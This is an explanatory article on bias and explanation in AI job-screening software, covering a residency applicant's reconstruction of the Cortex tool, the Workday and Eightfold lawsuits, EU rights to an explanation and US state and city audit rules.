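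Karvonen and Marks also found a preference for women, but the models they tested favoured Black candidates over White ones. The two teams used different models, job descriptions and instructions. An employer therefore can't infer from either result how its own screening prompt treats applicants, especially since newer models have replaced most of those tested.

### A residency applicant's reconstruction of a screening tool

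Chad Markey, a medical student, applied to 82 American residency programmes for the 2025–26 cycle and was repeatedly rejected. An autoimmune disease had forced him to take three leaves of absence, according to Futurism's summary of a WIRED investigation. He suspected that Cortex, a platform for reviewing applications, had counted the leaves against him. Its maker, Thalamus, told WIRED that about 1,500 residency programmes use it.

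*The Algorithm Ate My Residency* (Konkel, 2026), an article for the employment-law blog Labor Days, describes the test that followed. Markey generated 6,000 synthetic applicants and used AI coding assistants to build a program from the company's patents. The program's sentiment analysis, which rates how favourable a text sounds, scored medically accurate descriptions of a leave of absence much higher than the phrase "personal reasons".

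Markey therefore tested his own reconstruction, not Cortex. A patent describes a design that a company may not use, and it doesn't include the trained weights of a working product. His result shows that a system built along these lines could penalise an applicant for a discreet phrase, but not that Cortex did so. Both Konkel and Futurism nevertheless treat it as evidence about the real tool.

Thalamus denied that it had algorithmically scored or ranked any applicants in that cycle. On its website, it also rules out automatic filtering, selection or rejection. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) describes a narrower use of AI in Cortex, which reads grades from transcripts and converts them into percentiles so that programmes can compare schools. But Thalamus also describes a feature in which a language model looks for signs in personal statements, starting with an interest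 in an academic career, and marks them with a badge. The software that awards the badge is a text classifier, and a reader with thousands of applications may give the badge weight even though it isn't a ranking. On its website, Thalamus says that Cortex uses AI to normalise grades but also lists Cortex as having no AI features in use, so an applicant can't tell from the site what was running at a given time.

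The other evidence about Markey's rejections is weak. Only five of the 82 programmes confirmed that they weren't using Cortex, and nobody has established how many of the rest were. Markey received ten offers after he emailed programmes directly. Futurism calls this a smoking gun, but a personal email can succeed for many reasons, and he had no comparison group of similar applicants who hadn't passed through Cortex.

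Physicians have documented faults in the real product, Cortex, that are unrelated to leaves of absence. An editorial in the journal *Laryngoscope* reported that Cortex displayed wrong letter grades for some applicants. The company's chief executive said grades changed on screen because of a display problem that occurred when users clicked too quickly.

### What a changed phrase can and can't show

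An auditor with access to the real system could determine whether the phrase matters. Suppose the auditor submits 200 pairs of applications that differ only in how they describe a leave. The classifier invites 60 of the applicants who wrote "for personal reasons" and 74 of those who wrote "for medical treatment". In 18 pairs it invites only one of the two applicants, choosing the medical wording 16 times and the personal wording twice. Because nothing else differed within a pair, the wording caused these differences, provided that the classifier always gives the same answer for the same text.

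The result applies to those applications, those two phrases and that version of the software. If the auditor can only send applications to an employer and wait for replies, the result also includes the effect of the recruiters' choices.

The test can't identify the hidden feature responsible. At least three kinds of feature could have produced the same result:

- a feature that responds to the word "personal"
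- a feature that responds to vague explanations
- a feature that responds to medical vocabulary, which a hospital's past recruiters may have favoured

Further tests could narrow the possibilities. The first explanation becomes more likely if "personal achievement" also lowers the score, and the second if "for reasons I would rather not give" does. But two networks can give identical outputs for every possible text and still store their features along different axes, as in the example with experience and qualifications, so no number of outside tests can settle what happens inside the network. A researcher would have to change the feature's value directly, which requires internal access.

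An applicant penalized for taking medical leave may not need to know which feature caused the penalty, because the harm is the same regardless. A developer who wants to repair the classifier usually needs to know, because otherwise a different phrase may trigger the same penalty.

### Mobley v. Workday

Few applicants have sued over screening software. Experts quoted in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* suggest that many applicants don't know employers use it.

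Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations, in a federal court in California in 2023. He says that employers using its screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, in several cases within hours, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). He and the other plaintiffs allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. They rely on disparate impact, the legal principle that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it harms a protected group disproportionately, so they don't have to prove intent. The case concerns three features:

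- Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in a CV with those in a job advertisement. Workday says that most of its customers have never used it.
- Spotlight rates how well an application fits a job.
- Fetch searches an employer's past applicants for people to suggest for a current vacancy.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone the tools had screened. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, they argue that Workday used the same screening design for all its customers, so a court could decide for everyone at once whether that design discriminates.

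Judge Rita Lin has so far decided only which claims may continue and, provisionally, who may join them. In 2024 she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the case proceed. In May 2025 she allowed applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that on 22 June 2026 she let claims under California's employment law and the federal disability law proceed, and dismissed one about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday had objected that many of the jobs and applicants were outside California, but Duane Morris explains that Lin found it enough at this stage for the plaintiffs to allege that the company had designed, trained and run the software there. She hasn't yet ruled on whether the case can proceed as a class action, although ITPro's *‘The claims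 in the suit are false’* presented the June order as clearance for one.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to reject the proposed classes and break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says that two different companies built the features and trained them on different data, and that each employer switches them on and configures them separately. It also says there is no evidence that the features scored most of the 15,000. The plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs had obtained contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

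These are Workday's arguments, and some are stronger than others. If the features learned from different data, evidence about one is of little use for judging the other two, just as word scores from one classifier don't apply to another. Workday also points out that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. This proves little, because most applications fail anyway. If a feature raised the rejection rate from 90 to 95 percent, it would halve the number of interviews, yet nearly every applicant would still report rejections from both groups of employers.

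If the case continues, it could produce records of which applications each feature scored, how employers configured it and how often it favoured each group. The plaintiffs could win or lose on these records without anyone calculating a word score. An employer can also defeat a discrimination claim before a court decides whether it used AI, as shown by two recent decisions discussed in *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026).

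In one surviving claim, the plaintiffs allege that the tools filter people out through "proxy indicators" in the content of their applications, such as gaps in employment, which can disadvantage people with disabilities. Word scores would be a poor test of this because a gap isn't a word. If a CV lists one job from 2015 to 2018 and the next from 2021 to 2024, the gap appears only as the difference between 2018 and 2021. A scoring method would have to divide the effect between those two dates, and neither score would mean much alone. Changing 2021 to 2018 and running the software again would be a better test. That change also lengthens the second job, so the auditor would need another version of the CV to separate the two effects.

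### Kistler v. Eightfold

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, which ranks job applicants for large employers, on 20 January 2026. They allege that it secretly scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success", and that employers often discard low-scoring applicants before a person reads their applications. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) describes their main legal argument, that these scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law that covers reports about people for employment as well as credit.

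According to The Independent's *Job hunters sue AI hiring firm for ranking them without their knowledge*, Kistler has nearly 20 years' experience in product management but got no interviews for the senior jobs she sought at PayPal through the firm's platform. Microsoft rejected Bhaumik two days after she applied, but neither outcome shows what the software scored or why.

The parties also disagree about the inputs. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold collects social media posts, location data and information from website cookies. Jacobs reports in *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce* that the company says it uses only information from candidates and its customers. If the plaintiffs are right, a heat map of the CV would leave out part of what produced the score, even if its word scores were faithful.

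No court has made findings on any of this. Eightfold's motion to dismiss has awaited a ruling since the last brief on 9 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Your Adverse-Action Workflow Starts Too Late*. In 2024 a federal consumer agency issued guidance that such scores were likely to be consumer reports, but later withdrew it. The court may find that an exemption applies, or that Eightfold doesn't assemble information for the purpose the law requires.

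If the scores count as consumer reports, an employer would have to get the applicant's permission in advance. Before rejecting someone because of a report, it would have to give the applicant a copy and time to respond. Applicants could then see the score and dispute false data, such as a missing degree. They might still not learn which words had lowered the score. A right to correct data also doesn't help applicants whose data are accurate but include a phrase the classifier misreads, such as "no certificate".

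### The right to an explanation in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them. The EU Court of Justice clarified this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. The case arose after a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment.

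The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that a company might satisfy the duty by explaining how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

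Such an explanation could include a list of word scores, but the effect of a specific change fits the ruling better. The applicant who wrote "no java" would learn more from being told that the classifier would have invited them if they had left out "no" than from the Shapley values of the two words. Scores from an unfaithful method would probably not satisfy the ruling, because they don't describe the principles actually applied. Even faithful scores would need some context, such as the cutoff for an interview and any part of the application that the program cut.

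The right normally applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so an employer may argue that a recruiter made the final choice. That argument won't always succeed. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21), the court treated calculating a score as an automated decision in itself when another company relied heavily on the score.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask the employer for a clear explanation of the main elements of a decision and the AI system's role in it, even if a human also took part. The decision must affect them significantly, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including software that filters job applications, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

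The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these provisions, but amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules for recruitment and similar uses to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the postponed rules to define a high-risk system, so applicants probably can't rely on it before then. Word scores alone would not satisfy Article 86, because they don't show whether the software rejected the applicant automatically or a recruiter read the application first.

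### American state and city rules

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since 2023, requires employers to commission an annual bias audit of automated hiring tools and notify applicants before using them. The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. Word scores wouldn't satisfy a duty to report this ratio, and an employer can calculate it without knowing which words its classifier uses. A rejected applicant can't learn the reason for the decision from the ratio.

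Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and has required them to tell applicants when they use it in hiring. An employer can meet the notice requirement without explaining any particular rejection. Word scores could help an employer find a suspicious term, but the employer would still have to compare outcomes between groups to check for a discriminatory effect.

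Markey also made a data access request under New Hampshire's privacy law. Such requests are free, according to Labor Days. Laws of this kind generally give people access to the data a company holds about them, but not to the reasons for a decision. From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulations will let applicants ask a covered business how automated software used their personal data to produce its output in a hiring decision. Word scores could provide part of the answer, but the rule applies only when the software replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making.
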